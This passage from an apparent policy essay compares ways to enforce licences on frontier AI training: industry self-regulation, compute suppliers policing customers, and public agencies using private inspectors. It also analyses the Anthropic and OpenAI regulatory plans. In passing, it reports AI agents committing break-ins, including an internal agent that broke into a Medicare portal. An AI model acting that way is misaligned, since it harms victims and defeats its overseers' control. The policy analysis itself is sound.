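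The SEC's report of August 1996 found that dealers had harassed colleagues who narrowed their spreads. NASD had done too little about dealers who failed to honour their quoted prices or reported their trades late. It was much keener to pursue small firms whose customers were making quick profits at the dealers' expense. So members did want their rivals scrutinised, as Thomas predicts, but they meant the rivals who threatened their profits. NASD largely failed to punish breaches that most dealers committed and that cost only investors money.

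The SEC ordered NASD to make 14 changes, including substantial public representation in its governance, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), the industry now holds 10 of the 22 to 25 seats on its board. The chief executive holds one and public members hold the rest.

On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let it reverse that public majority. Bureaucracy Times reports that the new board would have 13 to 20 members, with one or two more industry governors than public ones. The smallest board would have seven industry governors and five public ones, plus the chief executive, and the largest would have ten and nine, plus the chief executive. FINRA points out that NASD's sale of Nasdaq in 2006 removed the conflict behind the 1996 order. It adds that professional staff now control enforcement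 decisions, and it would keep a public majority on its audit committee.

The complaint that FINRA is too gentle with the firms that fund it remains unanswered, although the sale of Nasdaq is a fair point. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than proper compliance. Kahn also cites the consultancy SLCG, which examined FINRA's power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". FINRA labelled none in the first year, although SLCG thought at least 13 qualified. SLCG advises on securities lawsuits and may not be neutral, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to bias alone.

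The SEC has also taken over more of the work. In the 1930s its chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted exchanges to lead while government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975 after self-regulation had fallen short, and an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the agency as now "standing in the room". FINRA and the exchanges jointly run a database of trading in American markets, and on 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of it. The agency's reason is that a system with 29 owners is difficult to administer, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. A shared register of training runs would involve fewer AI developers, but they would have just as much reason to argue about its contents.

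### Electricity companies

Companies on the North American grid have an unusually strong reason to care about one another's conduct, because their systems are connected and one company's failure can spread to others. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees while a faulty alarm system left the local company unaware of the danger. The failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. The industry's own body, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), had voluntary standards that should have prevented this, but the official investigation found that companies had violated several of them.

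Congress made the standards compulsory in 2005, and enforcement began in 2007. Regional bodies audit the companies under NERC's authority and propose penalties. NERC files each penalty with its supervisor, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), and the penalty takes effect after 30 days unless FERC decides to review it. The maximum penalty began at $1 million per violation per day and has since risen with inflation.

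In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty against one of its members, which the press identified as Duke Energy, for 127 violations of its security standards. The penalty was roughly 0.4% of Duke's 2018 profit of about $2.7 billion, but it was still more than a trade association without legal powers could have collected.

NERC's record on writing rules is worse. New standards normally need a two-thirds majority in a weighted industry ballot. After a cold spell shut down power stations in Texas in February 2011, federal and NERC investigators recommended that generators protect their equipment against freezing. NERC responded with a voluntary guideline. In February 2021 a harder freeze hit the state, power stations failed again, and more than 200 people died. NERC's first mandatory requirements for cold weather took effect in April 2023, 12 years after the original warning.

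Winter protection costs every generator money, so few in the industry had a reason to push for it. An AI body might be as reluctant to require long safety tests that delay every member's models. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject, but Thomas notes that FERC cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate. The supervisor he proposes could set a deadline and then write the rule itself, which seems a clear improvement on the electricity model.

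### Nuclear operators

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best evidence for peer pressure among licence holders. American utilities founded it in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, because they feared that another accident could close all their reactors. Joseph Rees (1994) called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. Roughly every two years, a team that includes engineers from other utilities inspects each plant, and INPO grades it from 1 (the best) to 5. The chief executives learn one another's grades at an annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the people whose businesses it endangers. A poor grade can also raise a utility's premium with the industry's mutual insurer. INPO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential.

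Embarrassment does not always work, as INPO found at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. It complained to the owner, Philadelphia Electric, for years with little effect. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the company's directors, and in early 1988 both the chairman and the president of Philadelphia Electric left. INPO's opinion mattered far more once the NRC had closed the plant. Rees compares the NRC to a gorilla in the closet and concludes that INPO depends on it.

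American reactors became more reliable. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had one or fewer. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Both organisations missed the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

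Most utilities of the 1980s also had regional monopolies, so an engineer from one company could study another's plant without learning anything that would help win its customers. The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill (2011) recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, but warned that oil companies compete and would worry about revealing their methods. AI developers have the same worry, probably to a greater degree, because an engineer on loan could take a valuable training technique back to their employer.

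### Chemical companies

American chemical manufacturers adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, after gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The main trade association required its members to accept the programme's codes on pollution and safety. But in the early years members assessed their own compliance, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

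Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the results of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. They took the pollution figures that 3,606 facilities had reported to the federal government from 1987 to 1996, weighted them by each chemical's toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted from its size and line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join, perhaps because they had more need of a good reputation, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

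Companies chose whether to join, so differences between members and other companies might come from the kind of company that joins rather than from the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for this, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In a companion study, however, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%.

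The two results are compatible because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its staff and damages the whole industry's reputation, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Companies apparently acted on shared advice where a failure would have harmed them, and elsewhere used their membership to deflect criticism. The association later required outside certification, so these studies are evidence about Responsible Care without outside supervision.

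Hassabis's body would begin in a similar way, with developers submitting their models voluntarily. He wants testing to become compulsory once it has proved effective, but he sets no date. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary testing but wants a precise roadmap to a mandatory system, as Kahn reports. The chemical industry's experience suggests that Bengio is right to insist on a roadmap. The companies that volunteer first may also be those that most need good publicity.

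### Would a dozen AI developers punish one another?

A law could give an AI body three features of the stronger cases: compulsory membership, its own inspectors and a public agency ready to step in. NERC acquired all three after 2003, while Responsible Care had none of them in the years King and Lenox studied. Under such a law, however, AI developers would still compete with one another, unlike the utilities, and the law could only partly make them feel that one company's failure would hurt them all.

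Some signs of that feeling appeared in 2026. After the government used export controls to force Anthropic to disable one of its models, it put similar pressure on OpenAI, Thomas notes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation into several leading developers as concern grew over break-ins by AI agents. But a developer can also profit from a competitor's disgrace. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the return of its models, according to Axios, and its customers could have tried a competitor's in that time, whereas people who lived near Three Mile Island could not switch to another nuclear utility.

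Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, compared with FINRA's 3,000. He concedes that this concentrates power, but argues that the public and the supervisor could watch so few companies closely, whereas a fraudster like Bernard Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. He seems right that misconduct is easier to detect in a small group, but it is also harder to judge and punish, because each member knows it may later be accused itself.

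Suppose five developers each face one accusation, and a strict ruling makes the accused lose 100 while each of its four competitors gains 10 from new customers. Over the five cases, each developer gains 4 × 10 = 40 and loses 100, so all five would be better off if the body were lenient. If each competitor gained 30 instead, each developer would gain 120 and lose 100, so all five would be better off with strict rulings. They would also be better off with strict rulings in the original case if each ruling saved every developer more than 12 by preventing a scandal that hurt the whole industry. The five savings would then exceed the shortfall of 60.

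These figures are invented, but they help to sort the licence conditions by how much incentive competitors have to enforce them. A developer that secretly exceeds the compute cap might train a better model than its competitors, so they have a lot to gain from catching it. Members of a cartel watch one another's output for much the same reason. Competitors' incentives to enforce weight security are mixed. If thieves used a stolen model in a major attack, the public might blame the whole industry, but the measures that prevent theft are expensive for everyone.

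Peer enforcement looks weakest for capability tests. Every developer would like a slightly higher score threshold for halting a run and slightly longer intervals between tests, and most of the harm from a bad test would fall on outsiders. Incident reporting has the same weakness, since the victims in 2026 included an Australian health agency as well as other AI companies. These two conditions address danger most directly, so an AI body run by its members might be lax about what the models can do even if it is strict about the size of training runs.

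### Capture and the exclusion of rivals

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is meant to control. Thomas replies that every form of regulation faces this danger, and that technology companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying. An SRO would at least move some of that influence into a formal public process. He is right about lobbying, but an SRO would also give the companies votes and depend on them for staff, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

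His July design answers the objection by having independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three, and by preventing anyone outside the board from dismissing the independent governors. He emphasises the protection from dismissal because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the existing independent ones. Thomas intends this rule to select people the industry respects, but it would also give the industry a veto. If there were five industry governors, any three could block a candidate with a reputation for being tough.

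FINRA's request of November 2026 is also a problem for the design. Thomas had cited the public majority on FINRA's board as a model in July, and less than four months later FINRA was trying to end it. Congress could write the balance of an AI board into the statute, which would make it harder to change quietly. Even then, a formal majority cannot prevent the "composition drift" that the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns about, in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board loses sight of the public's priorities.

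The levy on compute providers is meant to stop any one developer from using its contribution as leverage. It would help against a developer that owns no data centres. But Google develops frontier models and also sells computing power, so it would be both a member of the body and one of its main funders.

Thomas's best safeguard is the supervisor, which could write a rule if the SRO failed to, bring cases directly and punish the SRO for neglecting its duty. The histories of NERC and INPO both support him. But the supervisor would need expert staff of its own, as the FAA did with Boeing. He would build the agency around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office. But the office's director resigned in July 2026 after about three months in the job, and Kahn reports a belief that the office had lost influence in disputes within the administration. Guaranteed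 access to the models also matters. Developers currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic's chief executive would instead give a federal agency the power to block releases itself, without an industry intermediary, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

An industry body can also do harm if its established members write rules that they can easily meet and newcomers cannot, a tactic economists call raising rivals' costs. Baker Botts reports that the chairman of the FTC has warned AI companies against using safety concerns to build such a "moat". Thomas thinks the risk is smaller than in finance, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars and compliance would add little to that. He would also have the supervisor set the membership threshold, and public comment would let newcomers and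 their investors object to a rule before it took effect.

He is probably right about the money. Delay is a more serious barrier, because a newcomer with a competitive model may have only a few months before others overtake it. A rule that only staff with security clearance may run certain tests would barely affect a company that already employed them, but it could hold up a new one that had to wait for clearances. Thomas's plan would also leave some competitors without a vote. Foreign developers would have to meet the body's requirements without taking part in its governance, and companies offering open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) would answer only to the supervisor. Security is a good reason to keep a foreign company away from sensitive tests. Still, NASD was harshest on small firms that had little influence over it, and an AI body would be tempted to do the same.

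The Cato Institute essay proposes dividing the work among specialised private bodies that could only test and report, so that there would be much less to gain from capturing one. Each would test models for a particular danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, under the federal agency that already deals with that danger. The government would decide whether to punish a company or exclude it from the market, or would promptly review such decisions before they took effect. However, a dozen developers might be too few to support several competing testers. The compute cap and the named sites also have nothing to do with biology or cybersecurity, and the companies that run the data centres already hold most of the evidence on those two conditions.

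## Compute suppliers policing their customers

A cloud company has to know how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because it charges by the chip-hour. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that this makes it a natural intermediary between AI developers and a regulator. Companies in other industries already play a similar role. The law requires airlines to check passengers' identities and refuse to carry some of them, and banks watch for money launderers.

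### What a supplier knows

Heim and colleagues give the supplier four roles: securing the data centre against intruders, recording who used how much computing power, verifying that a customer's work matches what the customer has declared, and enforcing the rules by restricting or cutting off access. Record-keeping takes little extra effort because the supplier already collects most of the data. Verification is more demanding. If a developer claims to be training several small models that need no licence, the supplier has to check whether the pattern of use looks more like one large model, and tell the regulator if it does.

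Billing records and basic data on how the hardware is running would probably be enough for that check and for estimating the total computation. But the supplier cannot tell what went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, unless it can see the customer's code and data. The supplier's security usually stops opportunists but not a well-resourced attacker, and the customer decides which of its own staff can reach the weights. Under the invented licence, then, a supplier could police the compute cap and the named sites and share the work of protecting the weights. Its records might also help investigators reconstruct an incident.

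A cloud company can withdraw access at any time during a training run, which gives it an advantage over a chip seller, who loses control of the chips once they ship. Few companies can host a frontier run, so an agency would have far fewer intermediaries to supervise than a bank regulator has.

The Biden order of 2023 called for cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to domestic customers and then add verification and enforcement. The Commerce Department had proposed the customer checks but not put them into force when President Trump revoked the order, so there is no record of how they work in practice.

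### Duties under a compute licence

A compute licence could turn these roles into duties. Suppose the holder of the invented licence rents 56,000 chips at one site from one cloud company and 40,000 at the other site from a second. Before switching anything on, each company checks the agency's register to confirm that the training licence is valid, covers its site and belongs to the customer that signed the contract.

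The contract repeats the licence conditions. The customer agrees that the supplier may send usage figures to the agency and may suspend service for a breach without owing damages. Without such a clause, a supplier would risk a lawsuit whenever it cut off a customer, and would probably wait too long to do so. Existing contracts may well lack one. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) warns that current agreements may not give data centres the information they need even to comply with the latest export rules.

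Once the run starts, each company meters its own site. By day 100, at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, the first has counted about 1.94×10^26 FLOP and the second about 1.38×10^26. Both figures are well below the cap of 3×10^26, but together they exceed it by about 11%, so someone has to add them up. Heim and colleagues want suppliers to report in a standard form because a developer could otherwise escape the rules by splitting its work between suppliers. The simplest solution is for both companies to send daily totals to the agency, which tells them when the sum reaches the cap.

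The supplier's response to a breach depends on how clear the breach is. A supplier needs little judgement to cut off a customer that has no licence or has reached its cap. It could save the latest version of the weights first, so that the developer would lose days rather than the whole run if the supplier was wrong. For less certain breaches, Heim and colleagues suggest milder steps, such as reducing the number of chips while someone investigates. They also want to keep verification separate from enforcement, because a breach that the supplier finds may call for a fine rather than a shutdown. That seems sensible, and it would leave the agency to decide disputed cases.

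The suppliers also profit from the breach. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 96,000 chips bring in about $4.6 million a day, so the ten days past the cap are worth $46 million to the two cloud companies. They would have little reason to end the run promptly unless their own licences were at risk.

### What chip sellers missed

American export controls are the closest existing case, because they make private sellers check who is buying advanced AI chips and for what use. A seller needs a government licence to sell to certain destinations and buyers. It must also refuse an unlicensed sale if it has "knowledge" of a prohibited use. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness that such a use is highly probable, so a seller that ignores obvious warning signs is liable.

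Sellers' customer checks have missed some important buyers. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei and found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which US rules had barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC had apparently made the chip for another Chinese company, which denied any dealings with Huawei.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule for chip factories and packaging companies. They must now presume that certain advanced chips fall under the controls on data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026 the department narrowed the ways they can rebut that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting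 GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The Megaspeed affair involved much larger sales. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming firm and soon committed to buying $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Bloomberg put its Nvidia hardware imports at at least $4.6 billion by November 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*.

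American authorities began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Commerce Department did not blacklist Megaspeed until 23 November 2026. Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* reports that the department cited a significant risk of diversion, not proof. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

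Nothing in this timeline suggests that Nvidia found the problem through its own checks, since it stopped selling to Megaspeed only after investigators had asked for its records. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to know whether Nvidia had made a "robust effort" to prevent leakage. Nvidia still acted 17 months before the government did, but its list was internal. As late as October 2025 it was denying that Megaspeed had ties to China, so other sellers had little reason to stop. A compute licence should require a supplier that drops a customer over a suspected breach to tell the agency, which could then warn other suppliers.

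The affair also raises doubts about whether regulators can supervise a supplier as large as Nvidia, which might be able to resist them as well as its customers. According to a New York Times account that Lau and colleagues summarise, Commerce agents spent months on the case until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and it then passed to the Justice Department. The department says it followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating how much influence Nvidia had.

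Careful sellers cannot make up for a permissive government, as the H200 licences show. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers. The conditions in the licensing policy that followed in January included independent testing of the chips in the United States and screening by buyers of their own customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China. The New York Times found that some of the approved companies had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. A seller that checked only whether such a buyer had a licence would have found no problem. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China, so the conditions have not had a real trial.

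### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule filed on 16 November and in force three days later, makes chip sellers and foreign data centres responsible for stopping this. A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

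The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. For 16-bit numbers, this is 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5×10^17 FLOP/s. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) equates this to 758 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, these chips would perform about 2.4×10^24 FLOP in 90 days, less than a quarter of the European threshold for a single model. The rule therefore covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer.

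Sellers are liable for what they know, so they often have a reason not to ask awkward questions. The new rule counters this, which is its most useful feature for a training licence. It requires a seller to obtain information about the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre refuses or is unable to provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller can resolve the doubt before proceeding. A compute licence could similarly require a cloud company to assume that a very large job was an unlicensed training run if the customer would not explain it.

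The duties also continue after the sale. The seller must warn the buyer that a later change of use may need a licence, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The rule can apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre, and the operator is liable even if it played no part in importing them. Data centres that already serve the restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

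It is too early to know whether any of this works, and the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, where a training licence would matter most. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside export controls, and it had supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it power over remote access. The bureau now maintains that a 2023 rule already restricted the supply of chips to data centres whose main user was a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable". Suppliers can hardly police a rule whose meaning changes after they sign their contracts, so a licence would have to define their duties much more clearly.

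### Nvidia's location checks

On 30 November, the day before members of Congress were to question its chief executive, Nvidia said it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. The tool helps verify the identity and location of chips. It relies on both server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

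The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because a signal in optical fibre travels only about 200 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets the reply within three milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 600 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 300 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply. A slow reply proves less, because busy networks also cause delays.

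Such a tool would suit the named-sites condition of the invented licence, but it cannot identify who is renting the chip. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, only slightly more than the 96,000 in the invented training run. Nvidia also promises to inspect customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalty a cloud company would face for ignoring it.

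### What banks' experience suggests

Banks have policed their customers for decades, so the costs and results are better known. An American bank must verify who its customers are, monitor their transactions and report suspicious ones to the Treasury, normally within 30 days. It may not tell the customer about the report. The law protects the bank from being sued for making one, and a cloud company would need similar protection.

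The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the cost of these duties at 11 banks in 2020. They accounted for about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. The office also estimated that more than 72% of personnel at six federal law enforcement agencies had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The reports are clearly of some use, but these figures do not measure how much crime the reports prevented.

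Most suspicious-activity reports from banks seem to lead to no follow-up from law enforcement. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, surveyed 19 banks that had spent about $2.4 billion on anti-money-laundering work in 2017, reviewing around 16 million alerts and filing more than 640,000 reports. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to any follow-up. If that rate held for all 19, about one alert in 600 did. The institute wants lighter rules for its members, so it has a reason to publicise such figures, but independent assessments can be harsher. The researcher Ronald Pol estimated in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances, though his estimate is rough because nobody knows how much criminal money there is.

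In 2011 the economist Előd Takáts explained that banks report so much because failing to report a launderer risks a heavy fine, while an unnecessary report costs them little. As fines rise, banks report more doubtful transactions, until investigators can no longer pick out the serious ones. Takáts called this "crying wolf" and suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. Heavy reporting also does not guarantee careful monitoring. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after leaving some $18 trillion of transactions unmonitored over six years.

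Compute suppliers should find over-reporting easier to avoid than banks do, because they have so few large customers. If a bank's software flags 90% of payments that launder money and 1% of legitimate ones, then screening a million payments, 100 of which launder money, would produce 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. If suppliers screened 50 large training runs just as accurately, and five of the runs broke a licence condition, they would flag four or five of those and, more often than not, none of the compliant runs.

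The advantage depends on keeping the duty narrow. If suppliers had to report any "suspicious" use of AI chips, or if the law covered thousands of small customers, they would soon behave like banks. ControlAI's compute licence would reach data centres with about a hundred H100s, and the checks would probably cost the smallest the most relative to their size, as they do for small banks. Some might turn away unfamiliar developers, as banks have closed the accounts of whole groups of customers they consider risky. Suppliers should therefore report facts they can check, such as a missing licence or a total above the cap.

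### Developers that own their clusters

All of this assumes that the supplier and the developer are different companies. Google trains its models in its own data centres on chips it designs, and Meta also runs its own data centres. Heim and colleagues would treat a company's internal use like a customer's, so that no developer could escape the rules by claiming to have no supplier. But an employee would still have to report a colleague's project to the government. Boeing's delegated staff were in much the same position.

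Part-ownership causes a milder version of the same problem. Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with computing power, held about 27% of the company after its restructuring in October 2025. Suppose a supplier with such a stake noticed a customer running ten days past its cap, and the extra training would add $500 million to the customer's value. The supplier's share would be $135 million, about three times the $46 million in rent for all 96,000 chips, so it would have much more reason to ignore the breach than a cloud company with no stake.

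Smith's separate licences for clusters and training runs are one answer to collusion, because the state could punish Microsoft or OpenAI alone without having to prove a conspiracy. The threat of losing the compute licence would somewhat deter a company like Microsoft or Google, whose data centres also serve outside customers, because the loss would cost it far more than one training run could earn. But an agency might hesitate to close data centres that hospitals and banks depend on, so it would need lesser penalties, such as a ban on hosting further frontier runs.

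Another reply is to look further up the supply chain. The November rule already makes chip sellers ask about a data centre's customers, and Nvidia could tell an agency how many chips it had delivered to a developer that owned its cluster. Google's own chips would escape this check, although the factories that make them could report how many they produce. But neither a chip seller nor a factory can say what a developer did with the chips.

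The remaining option is outside checks on the supplier. A licence could bar a cloud company from acting as sole verifier for any developer of which it owns more than, say, 5%, and require an independent inspector to read the meters instead. At Google or Meta, an independent inspector would have to do all the verification, because no outside supplier controls the cluster.

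## State enforcement with private inspectors

In the fourth proposal, independent, accredited auditors inspect sites such as Google's data centres and gather evidence, and a public agency or a court decides whether the holder has breached its licence and what the consequences should be. Private firms carry out the inspections because they can hire people who understand the models, while judgment and punishment stay public for reasons that have little to do with expertise.

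### Why judgment should be public

Most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who neither work for the developer nor buy from it. Suppose a developer could fix a safety problem by delaying a release for two months, losing $300 million in sales. Without the delay, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that costs outsiders $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, so society should want the delay. But a company cannot lose more than it owns. If the developer is worth $200 billion, its expected loss is only $200 million, and it does better by releasing the model without the delay. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and larger damages in court do not solve it.

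Competitors would be poor judges of such a case because a lenient rule could benefit all of them, while a public agency at least has no sales to lose.

Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable. *Of course the government should regulate AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". He may be right, since most useful technologies hurt some people. But the people who might be hurt can vote out a government, but have no say in who runs OpenAI. They also seem to care about the subject. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

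Governments have sometimes been slow to regulate known dangers. Doctors had identified black lung, a disease of coal miners, by the mid-nineteenth century, but federal oversight of coal dust began only in 1969, as the Los Angeles Times notes. Governments can also act arbitrarily. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites two legal scholars who call measures like the June export controls on Anthropic "presidential regulation" and consider them less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Officials can have conflicts of interest too. A draft resolution by House progressives, quoted in Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*, alleges that the White House's AI adviser had invested in at least 449 companies tied to AI while pushing to remove government obstacles.

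These are good reasons to set out an agency's powers in law, require it to publish the reasons for its decisions, and provide a right of appeal. They are weaker reasons to let the industry judge itself, because an industry body would have its own conflicts of interest and would not answer to voters. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, draws on the history of banking to reach a similar view in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026). He accepts that a self-regulatory organisation could be one part of AI regulation, but argues that it is no substitute for public oversight. He also worries about rules that protect a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

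### The Anthropic and OpenAI plans

Two companies, both of which would need licences, published plans for federal regulation in June 2026. Both plans combine private inspectors with a public agency, but they differ on whether the agency could keep a model off the market.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test their models for the risks of cyberattacks, loss of human control, help with biological weapons, and automated research that could make the other risks worse, and would publish a report on these risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, examine the developer's most capable models, question the company, and publish a review stating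 where it disagreed.

As one option for legislators, Anthropic describes an agency that could act on any of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from a deployed model, even with its safeguards on.

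The agency could seek a fine or a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also suggests ways to limit this power, such as making the agency go to court for every remedy.

Under another of the suggested limits, "cabined discretion", the agency could not act on its own assessment of risk. If the evaluator found a new model safe but the agency's scientists thought it could help someone make a pathogen, the agency could challenge only the evaluator's independence, qualifications, time or access. If all of these were in order, it would have to allow the release. A private evaluator would then have the final say on whether the model is safe, which is the most important question, and the state would control only the punishment.

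The limit would protect developers from officials who invent a danger to punish a company they dislike, which is a reasonable fear after the events of June. A second evaluation would protect developers nearly as well. Anthropic already suggests that an agency could randomly assign highly rated evaluators to developers in high-stakes cases. The law could let the agency order such an evaluation whenever its staff disagreed with the first evaluator, and act if the second evaluator agreed with the staff.

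OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes requiring an independent audit every year and building up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Once CAISI had enough staff, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

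So if Congress underfunded CAISI, it would also be waiving the evaluations. Even if CAISI finished on time, a developer could publish a bad result, explain why it disagreed, and release the model anyway. Publicity would have some effect on a company with cautious customers, but OpenAI's plan offers little to restrain a company that does not mind criticism. This is hard to reconcile with the plan's statement that decisions on frontier risks belong to representative government and not to companies acting alone.

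Neither plan would do much to enforce the conditions of the invented licence during training. The agency in Anthropic's plan could act only against deployment, and a 90-day run could start and finish between two six-monthly reports. The duty to report incidents in OpenAI's plan applies to deployed models, so it might not have covered the internal agent that broke into the Medicare portal. But OpenAI also proposes that CAISI-certified organisations periodically assess internal use, weight security and internal monitoring, which could uncover such an incident later. In his November essay, Amodei goes further than either plan and proposes letting regulators block training itself.

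### How far enacted law goes

Illinois and the European Union have gone furthest in combining private inspection with decisions by public authorities. California and New York impose similar duties on developers but do not require an outside audit.

| Law | Who inspects | Who decides | Maximum penalty | Does it cover training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires, yearly from 2028 | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Partly: security of unreleased weights and risks from internal use |
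| California, SB 53 | No outside auditor required | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million per violation | Partly, as in Illinois |
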